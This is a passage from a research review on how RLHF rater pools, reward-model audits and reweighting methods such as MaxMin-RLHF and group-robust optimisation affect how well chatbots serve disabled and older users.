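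This fits with POPQUORN's differences between age groups, because a real difference in averages can still reveal little about an individual. Suppose that scores within each age group typically vary by about one point around the average (a standard deviation of one). With a gap of 0.31 points, a randomly chosen person aged 60 to 64 would find a comment more offensive than a randomly chosen person aged 18 to 25 about 59% of the time, so assuming that the older person was always more offended would be wrong in about four cases out of ten. Inferring a person's view from their group's average is called the ecological fallacy.

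Other data support the same conclusion. Orlikowski and colleagues cite research in which raters' characteristics explained less than 10% of the variation in ratings across several datasets. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation, or about 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27%.

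None of these analyses included disability, and most of the texts had nothing to do with it. Orlikowski and colleagues note that differences seem strongest when the text concerds the rater's own group, as when LGBTQ people judge homophobic comments. A figure for all 150 prompts can also hide a sharp disagreement about three of them. If blind and sighted raters differed only over answers with tables, and tables appeared in one answer in 50, blindness would explain very little of the variation in the whole dataset, even though it would explain most of the disagreement about tables.

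The evidence counts against guessing what someone wants from their age or diagnosis, but not against recruiting older and disabled people, because recruited raters supply their actual choices. If anything, the success of the identifying numbers suggests that developers need ratings from many individuals within each group.

### Unsettled preferences and the raters that filters remove

Some ratings may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people often answer a question without having a view, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. In the PRISM data, one person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, another person gave the maximum harm score to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and a zero to a reworded version. Across three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri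 and colleagues considered equivalent, 71% of people's paired scores were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 points apart.

If ratings are this unstable, some apparent differences between groups may be noise. Removing inconsistent raters is one remedy, but it can change the majority's verdict. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each of the 150 PluriHarms prompts and took a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful. Compared with draws from the full pool, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. They report that removing inconsistent raters reversed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but that figure appears to add the two results together, so the actual effect was probably smaller.

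Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency by sorting the prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and comparing how widely each person's scores varied within a theme with how widely random sets of that person's scores varied. Someone who gives a low score to a worried parent's question about self-harm and a high score to a request for methods therefore counts as less consistent than someone who considers every question about self-harm dangerous, though the first rater may have thought harder.

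The more consistent half of raters also rated prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average, so removing the less consistent half makes the pool stricter. People who manage a long-term illness might well judge questions about medication case by case, and a consistency filter could remove them for it, though there is no direct evidence that it does. Age and the other recorded traits did not predict who was inconsistent, which is mildly reassuring for older raters, but disability was not recorded.

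Filtering raters by how often they agree with other people poses a clearer risk. InstructGPT's soft cut-off, for example, was 75% agreement with the researchers. Suppose a blind rater never agrees with them when the choice is between a table and sentences, but agrees on 85% of other comparisons. If a fifth of the comparisons are between a table and sentences, her overall agreement is 68%, which is below the cut-off.

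*Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) supports this concern. It tested three common methods for filtering out careless raters on fairly subjective tasks. With most of them, removing more people reduced the variety of opinions without catching careless raters more accurately. Many careless raters gave answers much like everyone else's, and those who could be reliably identified tended to repeat a fixed pattern. Sincere people with minority opinions stood out more and could be removed instead. The methods worked best when they removed very few people.

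*NUTMEG* (2025) simulated a minority of raters who systematically disagreed with the majority. Standard methods for estimating raters' reliability could make good raters look bad. The paper's own method estimates separate answers for the majority and the minority. It recovered most of the minority's true answers, even though the minority supplied only a quarter as much data. It was still less accurate for the minority, and its accuracy fell further as the number of careless answers rose. It also requires knowing which group each rater belongs to, and few preference datasets record whether raters are disabled.

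Neither test involved disabled raters, so it is not known how often developers remove them for sincere disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each rater a few of the same items again later, which would avoid much of the problem. A blind rater who chooses sentences both times would pass, no matter how many sighted raters disagreed with her.

Even this check could penalise someone whose pain or fatigue varies from day to day, if those changes affect their ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress and working conditions can shift what raters prefer, perhaps for many raters at once. In that case, averaging their ratings would not remove the effect. The paper describes how to test this idea but has no results yet.

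### Judging offence and judging helpfulness

In nearly all these studies, raters judged whether text was offensive, impolite, unfair or harmful. People more often ask chatbots practical questions, such as which bus to take or how to cancel a subscription, and groups that disagree about what is offensive may still want the same answers to those. The one-point gap on ableist comments therefore can't show how much disabled and non-disabled people differ over everyday answers.

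Helpfulness ratings depend on how each rater interprets the word "helpful". Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. For this reason, someone newly diagnosed with multiple sclerosis and someone who has had it for 20 years might choose different answers about fatigue, even if they agreed about which answer was kinder and which was more practical. Checking each person's consistency would not reveal this difference, because both could apply their own meaning every time. A more specific question, such as which answer would be easier to act on today, would help separate a difference in interpretation from a difference in need.

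Two results come closer to the choices used to train chatbots. In their follow-up study, Smith and colleagues showed just over 100 disabled people two sets of notes on an ableist story. GPT-4o had written one set. The researchers had compiled the other from disabled participants' annotations, using GPT-4o to draft summaries that they then edited. Readers believed that both sets came from AI. They agreed with each set about 72% of the time, but 43.9% preferred GPT-4o's overall, while 23.4% preferred the set based on disabled people's annotations. The rest had no preference.

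The readers seem to have preferred GPT-4o's version for its clarity and structure, while valuing the emotional depth of the human version. The human version may have been at a disadvantage because annotators were instructed to sound objective and leave out personal experience. Even so, the result suggests that disabled readers may not always prefer what disabled contributors write. When Phutane and colleagues asked 40 disabled people about the four models' explanations of ableism, participants did not favor any one model. They found many of the explanations generic, clinical or condescending.

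Neither study asked non-disabled people to make the same choice, so neither can show whether they would have chosen differently. There seems to be no published study, large enough to be informative, that compares how disabled and non-disabled people choose between the same everyday answers.

A study comparing groups of raters can be small if it focuses on answers that some people cannot use. Suppose 90% of blind raters would choose instructions that name a button over instructions that give only its colour, while sighted raters would split evenly. If each person made one choice, a study would need about 20 blind and 20 sighted raters to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the figures were 55% and 50%, as they might be for a slight difference in taste, it would need about 1,600 people in each group.

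## What audits of trained reward models show

Researchers can audit a trained reward model without knowing who its raters were. They have it score answers, then compare the scores with the opinions or choices of different groups of people. These audits suggest that reward models match some age groups a little better than others and score answers less accurately when the text is in African American Language. On disability, researchers have tested reward models for stereotypes about disabled people, but not for agreement with disabled people's own choices.

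### Turning scores into opinions

Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, starts from multiple-choice questions in opinion surveys. One asks how likely it is that robots or computers will do your type of work within 30 years, with four answers from "definitely" to "definitely not". The auditor pairs the question with each answer in turn, and the reward model scores each pair. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

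$$P(c) = \frac{e^{r_c}}{\sum_k e^{r_k}}$$

With only two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. If the four answers score 1, 2, 1 and 0, their shares are 20%, 53%, 20% and 7%.

The auditor compares these shares with a group's answers. Suppose 10% of people over 65 chose the first answer, 30% the second, 40% the third and 20% the fourth. Yang measures the difference with the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps along the scale that answers would have to move to turn one set of shares into the other. Here it is about 0.56 steps. The largest possible distance on a four-point scale is 3, so the alignment on this question is 1 − 0.56/3, or about 0.81. The average over all the questions is the alignment between the reward model and the group, where 1 is a perfect match. For questions whose answers have no natural order, Yang uses a different distance.

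The alignment depends partly on the scale of the scores. Doubling all four scores in the example leaves the answers in the same order, but the alignment falls to 0.78. Comparing how well one reward model matches different groups is therefore safer than comparing the alignment of different models.

### Whose opinions the scores match

Yang tested seven open reward models in 2024, including Starling, UltraRM and three from the OpenAssistant project. The main comparison covered 60 groups, defined by 12 characteristics such as income, religion and age, and used 493 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. Yang ranked the groups by alignment with each reward model and averaged the ranks.

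| Age group | Place among the 60 groups |
|---|---|
| 30–49 | 11th |
| 18–29 | 28th |
| 50–64 | 33rd |
| 65 and over | 49th |

The closest matches included people with incomes below $30,000, people whose education ended at high school and people from the South. Hindus, Buddhists and people who called themselves very liberal were the weakest matches.

The reward models largely agreed on the order of the groups. The average Spearman correlation between their rankings, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.67 for all groups and 0.8 for the age groups. There were only four age groups, so two rankings that differ by one swap of neighbours have a correlation of 0.8. Yang also compared the reward models with participants in the PRISM dataset, where the models agreed less on the order, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.66 depending on the characteristic.

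The ranking could reflect reward models that score every answer nearly the same, rather than raters who were mostly in their thirties and forties. Such a model produces almost equal shares, which are closest to those of a group whose members are evenly divided. Groups that tend to agree among themselves, such as the very liberal and the very conservative, would rank low with every such model, and both did. People over 65 may rank 49th for the same reason. Researchers could test this by ranking the groups by how far their answers are from an even split. If the order were much the same, the original ranking would be weak evidence about who the raters were.

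Ranks also don't show how large the gaps are. Yang found that alignment varied much more between reward models than between groups. On PRISM, overall alignment ranged from 0.73 for one model to 0.93 for another.

Like PRISM, the Pew data have no field for disability, so Yang could place people over 65 on the scale, but not blind or chronically ill people.

Yang also tried to improve the match by adding a group's identity to the prompt, either by telling the reward model to answer as if it were in a particular age group or by giving a short self-description. The effects were small, and most models matched the groups better without these prompts. A developer therefore can't assume that telling a reward model the user is over 65 will make it score answers as older people would. The experiment doesn't show whether a specific request, such as "I use a screen reader, so no tables", would work better.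 Unlike an age, such a request states a requirement the answer must meet.

### Agreement with people's own choices

*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) compares reward models with PRISM participants' ratings of chatbot answers, a more direct way to study helpfulness than opinion surveys. When a participant had scored several answers to the same prompt, the researchers split the scores into pairs and checked whether a reward model put each pair in the same order. The agreement rate is the share of pairs where it did. For each characteristic, the researchers reported the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates.

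Across nine reward models, the gap between age groups ranged from 1.0 to 5.4 percentage points. A five-point gap means that a reward model mispredicts the preferred answer in one more comparison out of every 20 for the worst-served age group than for the best-served. The differences were statistically significant for every model except the largest, though Li and colleagues caution that larger models also had different training data.

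Gaps between religious groups were larger, from 7.8 to 16.1 points, but the method tends to exaggerate gaps. The difference between the highest and lowest of several groups is above zero even when only chance separates them, and it grows when some groups are very small. The significance test also treats every comparison as independent, although each participant contributed many. The age differences may therefore be less certain than they look, and the size of the gap doesn't show which age group did worst.

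In a survey, participants rated the importance of qualities such as creativity, factuality and safety from 0 to 100. The ratings of people under 24, people over 55 and retired people were among those that differed most from other groups'. A reward model that learned mainly from people in the middle of the age range would probably fit these groups worst.

A further test in the same study is weaker evidence because no older person wrote any of the answers. The researchers had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each age group would, then scored the answers with a reward model. Answers in the voice of people aged 25 to 34 averaged −5.37, and those in the voice of people over 65 averaged −5.58. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of that size would give the younger version about a 55% chance of being preferred. The lower score may reflect a caricature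 of old age that real people over 65 might also have disliked.

### Stereotypes about disabled and older people

BBQ, a test of social bias, is the only one of Yang's four datasets that covers disability. Each item describes a situation, asks a question and offers three answers. An item in this style might mention two colleagues, one of whom uses a wheelchair, and ask which of them is bad at the job. If the text gives no evidence, the correct answer is that nobody can tell. Other items supply evidence, and the correct answer may fit the stereotype or contradict it. The answer that the reward model scores highest counts as its choice.

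Yang reports that reward models did worse on disabled groups than on groups such as women and Hispanic people, whether their overall test scores were good or bad. The most detailed figures are for a weak model called Beaver, which never chose "unknown". With that option removed, guessing would be right half the time, and Beaver was right about 45% of the time.

| Group in the question | Beaver's correct answers |
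|---|---|
| Autistic people | 43.2% |
| Disabled people, type not specified | 44.2% |
| Blind people or people with low vision | 45.0% |
| Deaf people | 45.7% |
| Older people | 45.6% |
| People who are not old | 46.2% |

These figures show little sign of a special problem with disability or age. Beaver did about as badly on these questions as on the rest. The broader finding about disabled groups comes from results with all three answers available, so part of the problem may be that reward models tended not to choose "unknown" when the question was about disability.

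Even a perfect score on BBQ would show only that a reward model avoids certain assumptions about blind people. The model could still give its highest scores to answers that blind people can't use, because BBQ doesn't test preferences such as a blind rater's choice between a table and sentences.

In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 models. Some were chatbots trained directly on preferences, so the researchers calculated their implied scores. They could compare the results for 24 models with scores on RewardBench, a standard test of how well a reward model picks the better of two answers. Models with higher RewardBench scores were better at recognising safe and morally acceptable answers (rank correlation 0.80) and more likely to avoid stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52). For gender the correlation was −0.37, which suggests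 that higher-ranked models did slightly worse, but it was not statistically significant.

An overall bias score can hide these differences. Skywork-8B, a popular reward model, chose the continuation that contradicted a stereotype in 49% of pairs, which looks almost neutral. But it did so in 57% of pairs about race and only 36% of pairs about gender, and these opposite tendencies cancelled out in the total. If a test like this included disability but reported only the total, it could hide a strong bias against disabled people in the same way.

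The stereotype tests covered race, religion, gender and profession, but not age or disability. Ghazaryan and Dönmez also ran a safety test that included 161 pairs on discrimination, the weakest safety category for four of the five models they studied closely. They report discrimination as a single category, with no separate result for discrimination against disabled people.

Their results also show that a model can appear unbiased for the wrong reason. InternLM2-7B was the best of the five at avoiding stereotypes, but it also scored an irrelevant sentence above a relevant, stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. When the researchers added an explicit instruction to continue the text, much of this behaviour disappeared, and so did the model's overall tendency to avoid stereotypes. A reward model that avoided stereotypes about disability by favouring answers that changed the subject would not help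 a disabled user who had asked about disability.

### When the text itself is unfamiliar

A reward model can also serve a group badly because it scores text in their language less accurately. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rejected Dialects* with African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, each with a better and a worse answer, and used a program to translate the prompts and answers into African American Language. Speakers of the language helped check the program's rules.

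All 17 reward models picked the better answer less often after the text was translated from mainstream English, by 4 percentage points on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. In mainstream English, a reward model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that gave the number. When the prompt was translated to "What my partner iPhone PIN?" and the answers were changed to match, the model preferred the answer with the number.

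Some of the drop may come from the translation. In an earlier evaluation, people rated the output of one of the two translation tools highly for preserving meaning (4.69 out of 5) but only moderately for naturalness (3.01). When Mire and colleagues compared the raw scores, all 17 models scored mainstream English higher than the machine translations. But on 2,365 pairs of texts written or translated by people, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher, and two showed no significant difference. The reward models may have given lower scores to unnatural wording as well as to the dialect. The human-written texts had no prompts, though, which makes their scores harder to interpret.

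Some disabled people also write in ways that may be rare in reward models' training data. A dyslexic person may spell the same word differently in two sentences. Someone with aphasia, a language difficulty that often follows a stroke, may leave out small words, as may someone who selects words one at a time on a communication aid. The iPhone prompt is a suggestive parallel, because the only changes were the loss of "is" and a possessive ending.

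The comparison has limits. African American Language has consistent rules, which a model can learn from enough text, while spelling errors and missing words vary from person to person. A chatbot would also usually reply to a dyslexic user in standard English, so only the prompt would be unusual. Mire and colleagues translated the answers too, which probably made the reward models' task harder. But real aphasic writing may be much harder to interpret than a prompt with one word missing. The 4-point drop is a reason to test reward models on such writing, but it doesn't predict the size of the effect.

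Researchers could reuse most of this method by asking people with aphasia to write their own versions of ordinary requests, leaving the answers in standard English, and counting how often the reward model's choice changed. They would also need to check that each writer agreed with the benchmark's original ranking, because a person with aphasia might reasonably prefer a short answer marked as worse in the benchmark.

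### The audit that is missing

No published audit seems to score a reward model against comparisons made by people known to be disabled. Li and colleagues come closest, since they used real people's choices and knew those people's ages. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) also measured fairness between groups in reward models, but Li and colleagues list it as covering one characteristic with synthetic data.

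The missing audit would need two sets of prompts. The first would be a sample of everyday requests, including ones from disabled and older people, with answers from several chatbots, to show how often disagreements arise in ordinary use. The second would have pairs of answers that differ in one feature, to show which needs the reward model misses. For example, one answer might use a table and the other sentences, one might identify a button by colour and the other by name, or one might give a general warning and the other advice that allows for an existing illness. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) offers a pattern for the second set. It tested five ways for a chatbot to respond to a request, including different kinds of refusal, and compared five reward models' scores with users' own perceptions.

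The raters should include separate groups of screen-reader users, people over 65, and people with a condition that causes fatigue, rather than one group labelled "disabled". A comparison group should have a similar spread of education and, except when age is the subject, similar ages. All raters should judge the same pairs of answers on a site that works with their equipment, and base their choices on their own needs rather than guess what a typical user wants. Each rater should see a few pairs twice so researchers can tell a settled preference from a guess.

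An AI judge would be a poor substitute for these raters. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) examined how small language models represent the answers that PRISM participants chose and rejected. The representations of the two kinds of answer were distinguishable before preference training, but much less so afterwards. This suggests that a model trained on mainstream preferences may lose information about other people's preferences.

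Researchers could use Li and colleagues' agreement rate as the main measure, calculated separately for each group, but they should compare it with how often members of the group agree with one another. Suppose sighted raters agree with one another on 70% of pairs and blind raters on 80%. A reward model that matches each group's choices 68% of the time does nearly as well as possible for sighted people but misses much of what blind people agree on, even though its agreement rate is the same for both groups. Galatolo and Beloucif trained a simple predictor on no more than 500 labelled pairs, which suggests another check. Researchers could train a similar predictor on some blind raters' choices and test whether it predicts other blind raters' choices better than the reward model does. If it does, the reward model has missed a learnable pattern.

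Suppose that on the everyday prompts a reward model agrees with non-disabled raters 65% of the time and with blind raters 60% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, an audit would need about 1,470 independent comparisons from each group. The real number is higher because one person's choices tend to resemble each other. If each person judged 30 pairs and the correlation between one person's results were 0.05, the audit would need about 120 people per group. The second set of prompts would need far fewer people. If the agreement rates were 70% and 50% and each person judged ten pairs, about 13 people per group would be enough, though the pairs should vary so that the result does not depend on one unusual table.

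Even if an audit found a gap, the raters might not have caused it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten reward models and found that their values differed according to the language model each was built from. Those built from Meta's Llama favoured words associated with agency, such as achievement and competence, while those built from Google's Gemma favoured words associated with communion, or warmth towards others. To isolate the effect of raters, researchers could train two reward models from the same language model, using the same prompts and answers but ratings from two equally large pools, one with disabled raters and one without. Repeating this with a second language model would show whether the result depended on the language model used.

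The audits described here all used open reward models, so their results may not apply to those used to train ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Such audits require only a reward model's scores, so OpenAI, Anthropic or Google could let outside researchers submit pairs of answers and receive the scores without releasing the model or identifying its raters.

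## What pooling does to a small group, and what reweighting can repair

Recruiting more blind raters may not be enough to fix a reward model that serves blind users badly. A small group whose preferences differ sharply from the majority's can be outvoted even when its share of the raters matches its share of the population. Developers could instead give some raters' judgments more weight, train the model to improve results for whichever group it serves worst, or model each rater separately. These methods address different parts of the problem, and researchers have tested most of them on invented groups.

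### When a small group is outvoted

Suppose that 90% of blind raters prefer a train timetable in sentences to one in a table, while only 30% of other raters do. If blind raters supply a share $s$ of the comparisons, the proportion of all comparisons that favour sentences is

$$P = 0.9s + 0.3(1-s) = 0.3 + 0.6s$$

When $s$ is 5%, $P$ is 33%, and when $s$ is 20%, $P$ is 42%. The reward model will score sentences higher only if $P$ passes 50%, which requires $s$ to be more than one third. Blind people make up far less than a third of the population, so even a pool that matched the population exactly would train the reward model to score the table higher.

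In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) derive the general case. The pooled preference is the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the pool, and a reward model with enough data learns that average. They also prove that the resulting chatbot must fall short of the best one for a particular group by at least a certain amount. This minimum shortfall is larger when the group's preferences are more distinctive, and it is proportional to one minus the group's share. Raising the share from 5% to 20% therefore lowers the minimum by only about a sixth, though the actual shortfall could shrink faster.

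Reinforcement learning can greatly amplify a narrow majority preference. When 42% of comparisons favour sentences, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the table a reward about 0.32 higher. In the standard solution, training multiplies the chatbot's original odds of using the table by $e^{0.32/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model. If the chatbot originally used both layouts equally and $\beta$ is 0.1, it will end up using sentences about 4% of the time. If only 5% of raters are blind, it will use sentences in fewer than one in a thousand answers.

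The share a group needs depends on how other raters feel about its preferred answer. The table below assumes that 90% of the group prefers that answer.

| Other raters who prefer the same answer | Share of comparisons the group must exceed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0% |
| 45% | 11% |
| 40% | 20% |
| 30% | 33% |
| 10% | 50% |

Proportional representation can therefore get a small group things that other people hardly mind, such as instructions that give a button's name as well as its colour. But a 5% group can change the result only if about 48% of everyone else already favours its answer.

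### What a choice between two answers leaves out

Outvoting a minority can be fair. If an answer's layout matters equally to everyone, following the majority pleases more people. The case for protecting a minority is stronger when its members have more at stake than the majority.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Its developer asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for students from low-income families. Most customers are better off and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The majority gains slightly, while poorer students lose information they need to plan how to pay for college. The researchers call a customer's income "hidden context" because it affects the choice but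 is never given to the reward model. Disability is also hidden context in most preference datasets.

The timetable could produce the same result. Suppose a table is ten points less useful than sentences to each blind user and 0.2 points more useful to each sighted user. If 5% of users are blind, the table loses 0.5 points per user on average and gains only 0.19, so sentences are more useful on average, but 95% of people would choose the table. Collecting more comparisons would not help, because each one records only which answer the rater preferred. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average-usefulness ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

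Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also point out that raters cannot separate their own preference from their view of the public good in a comparison. A sighted rater who likes tables but would happily give them up for blind users has no way to record that.

What training does recover, according to a theorem in *Distributional Preference Learning*, is the ranking produced by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another answer:

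$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random from all the answers, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score. Real training meets these conditions only roughly.

The Borda count is a majority vote when there are two answers, but with three or more it can favour a compromise. For example, 60 sighted and 40 blind raters might compare a table, a short summary followed by a table, and plain sentences. The sighted raters rank them in that order. The blind raters put the summary version first, then the sentences, then the table. An answer's score is the average share of raters who prefer it to each of the other answers. The table scores 0.6, because 60% of raters prefer it to each of the others. The summary version is preferred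 to the table by 40% of raters and to the sentences by all of them, so it wins with 0.7, even though most raters prefer the table.

The outcome depends on which other answers are available. If 18 answers replaced the plain sentences in every rater's ranking, the summary version would win whenever more than 5% of raters were blind. A developer might therefore help a small group by including more varied answers, provided that most raters prefer the compromise to the added answers.

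The Borda count still understates severe needs. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it equals the average percentile at which raters place an answer among all possible answers. Someone's lowest-ranked answer gets the same percentile whether it is slightly dull or completely unusable. The researchers also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If all 60 sighted raters falsely chose the plain sentences over the summary version, the summary version's score would drop to 0.4 and the table would win. Paid raters who don't know which model they are training have little reason to do this, but users voting on answers in a product they care about might.

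To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model to give each answer a range of possible scores. A wide range suggests that raters disagree because of something the data doesn't record. They tested the method on Anthropic's comparisons, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the model, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers mixed the two without labeling which was which.

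The researchers then used the low end of each range as the score, which penalises an answer that might be very bad by one of the hidden standards. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the best cautious version. The cautious version was two percentage points less accurate on helpfulness. For disabled raters, the advantage of this method is that nobody has to record who is disabled. But each standard supplied half the data in this test, and a group supplying only 5% would affect the range much less. The range also doesn't show whether a disagreement reflects a blind rater's need or another rater's whim.

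### When the prompt states the need

A reward model scores an answer together with its prompt, so it can learn to score prose above tables when the prompt includes "I use a screen reader" and tables above prose otherwise. Sighted raters no longer have to vote against their own taste, because they can see from the prompt whom the answer is for, but they have to know what a good answer for that person looks like.

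The earlier equation still applies if $s$ now means the share of raters who have this knowledge. Suppose they pick the usable answer 90% of the time, while the others follow their usual taste and pick it 30% of the time. The usable answer wins only if more than a third of the raters know which one it is. Blind raters are more likely to have this knowledge, but other raters can learn it.

Kim, An and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, asked six blind or low-vision people to judge descriptions of street scenes on fear, sufficiency, conciseness, overall quality and whether they could act on them. The participants strongly preferred a brief overview followed by details. They also wanted directions and distances in metres or steps, which they found more useful than general warnings to watch out for cars.

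The researchers turned these preferences into a template and a set of criteria. Twenty-five sighted people then scored about 2,100 descriptions, with two or three judging each one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that sighted raters cannot authentically judge blind people's experience. They therefore replaced the fear criterion with checks for hazards and invented details, and split the question of whether someone could act on a description into separate questions about the accuracy of its directions and distances.

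This division of labour makes sense for facts in a photograph, which a sighted person can check, but is less convincing for length. The blind participants had mixed views on how much detail to include, and a sighted rater's score for conciseness cannot show how much suits a particular user. The researchers say they did not collect all the ratings from blind people because of safety and the difficulty of recruiting.

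*PAVE* (2026) applies a shared set of communication requirements for blind and low-vision users throughout the training of a model that answers questions about first-person video. Its reward puts correctness ahead of the other requirements. Both projects can do this because their intended users are known in advance, whereas a general chatbot usually has to wait for the user to mention a need.

### Giving some raters more weight

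Polling companies correct a lopsided sample by population weighting, and a developer can do the same with raters. Each rater's weight, $w$, is the group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. The cost is lower precision, measured by the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. If all the weights are equal, it is the number of raters. In Anthropic's red-team survey, two of the 115 respondents were 65 or over. To raise them to 20% of the total weight, a developer would give each of them a weight of 11.5 and each of the other 113 a weight of about 0.81. The weights add up to 115 and their squares to about 339, so the effective sample size falls from 115 to about 39. On a question that splits the raters evenly, the margin of error grows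 from about 9 percentage points to 16.

The older group's view still comes from two people. Each holds 10% of the total weight, so if one changes her mind, the pooled result moves by ten points. If 70% of all people over 65 prefer a certain answer, there is a 9% chance that two picked at random would both reject it. The weighted data would then show people over 65, a fifth of the population, as unanimously against it.

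Even modest recruitment would work much better. If ten of the 115 raters were 65 or over, weighting them up to 20% of the sample would leave an effective sample size of 99. But the formula treats each rater as one observation, so the real precision is lower when a few people supply most of the comparisons. Weighting also requires linking each comparison to the rater's age, which Anthropic's anonymous survey did not allow.

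Population weighting can't prevent blind raters from being outvoted, either. Weighting them to their correct share of 5% still gives answers written in sentences only 33% of the vote. For those answers to win, blind raters would need more than a third of the total weight, so each would have to count more than 9.5 times as much as anyone else. In a pool of 100 raters with five blind people, this would reduce the effective sample size to about 37. It would also give those five a third of the influence over poems and code, where blindness may be irrelevant.

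A developer could give a small group's ratings extra weight only on prompts where that group's needs are relevant. The InstructGPT paper suggests something similar for text that particularly affects a minority. Someone then has to identify those prompts, which is easy for a question about screen readers but harder for one about train times.

Developers can also decide whom to ask before collecting the data. If they use AI to fill in missing ratings, the people whose preferences it imitates less accurately end up poorly represented. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes allocating a limited number of human ratings according to how much a new rating would improve the data on a person, how good that data already is, and any priority the developer has assigned.

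Ding and colleagues prove that the method makes the best decisions given its own estimates. Those estimates are probably least reliable for people unlike anyone else in the data, who may be the most important people to find. Still, the method replaces guesses with real choices, which giving more weight to the same two people cannot do.

### Training for the worst-served group

Worst-group training changes what the chatbot is trying to achieve. Ordinary training raises the average score, while MaxMin-RLHF raises the score of whichever group is doing worst. It works as follows:

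1. The algorithm sorts raters into groups by their choices. It starts with a fixed number of reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each model on its assigned raters, and repeats. If the developer already knows the groups, it can skip the sorting and train one reward model for each.
2. Each group's reward model scores the chatbot's current answers, and the algorithm picks the group with the lowest average.
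3. A round of reinforcement learning raises that group's score, with the usual penalty for straying from the starting model.
4. The algorithm scores the answers again, and a different group may now be the lowest.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested this with GPT-2, a small language model, on film reviews. They generated comparisons in which an 80% majority preferred positive reviews and a 20% minority preferred short ones. Ordinary training produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. One review could satisfy both groups, just as a timetable could include a summary above its table. When no response can satisfy everyone, the method can only shift some of the loss from one group to another.

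In a larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated raters with two different sets of preferences. When the groups were the same size, an ordinary reward model predicted 70% of one group's choices. When that group was outnumbered two to one, accuracy fell to 49%, no better than guessing, and at ten to one it fell to 42%. Accuracy for the majority rose from 67% to 72%, so a developer who checked only that group would have thought the reward model was improving.

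The researchers then trained chatbots and had GPT-4 compare their answers with the starting model's. By the minority's standards, the MaxMin chatbot won 60% of the time, compared with 45% for a chatbot trained on the ten-to-one pool. By the majority's standards, the figures were 57.5% and 55%, so the minority's gain did not visibly harm the majority. But the test used only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 both supplied the ratings and judged the comparisons. The sorting step was also easy, because there were two groups of equal size whose members all followed a written description.

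Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the same idea without a separate reward model. The chatbot trains directly on the comparisons, and each prompt is labelled with the rater's group. Every group starts with a weight. At each step, the algorithm draws a comparison, measures how badly the chatbot predicts the rater's choice, and raises the weight of that rater's group by an amount that depends on the error. It then rescales all the weights to add up to 1 and adjusts the chatbot in proportion to the group's new weight. The algorithm draws comparisons from small groups less often, so it includes a correction for group size to keep those groups from losing out.

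For example, suppose two groups of equal size each have a weight of 0.5, and their errors are 1.2 and 0.6. With a step size of 0.5, the algorithm multiplies the first weight by $e^{0.6}$ and the second by $e^{0.3}$. After rescaling, the weights are about 0.57 and 0.43. If the first group's error stays higher, its weight keeps growing.

The group-robust method differs from population weighting because its weights depend on each group's errors as well as its size. In simulations with two groups of equal size but different preferences, weighting by size had no effect, while the group-robust method reduced the larger of the two groups' errors. A model trained on a pool with enough disabled raters could therefore still serve them badly if their choices were harder to learn.

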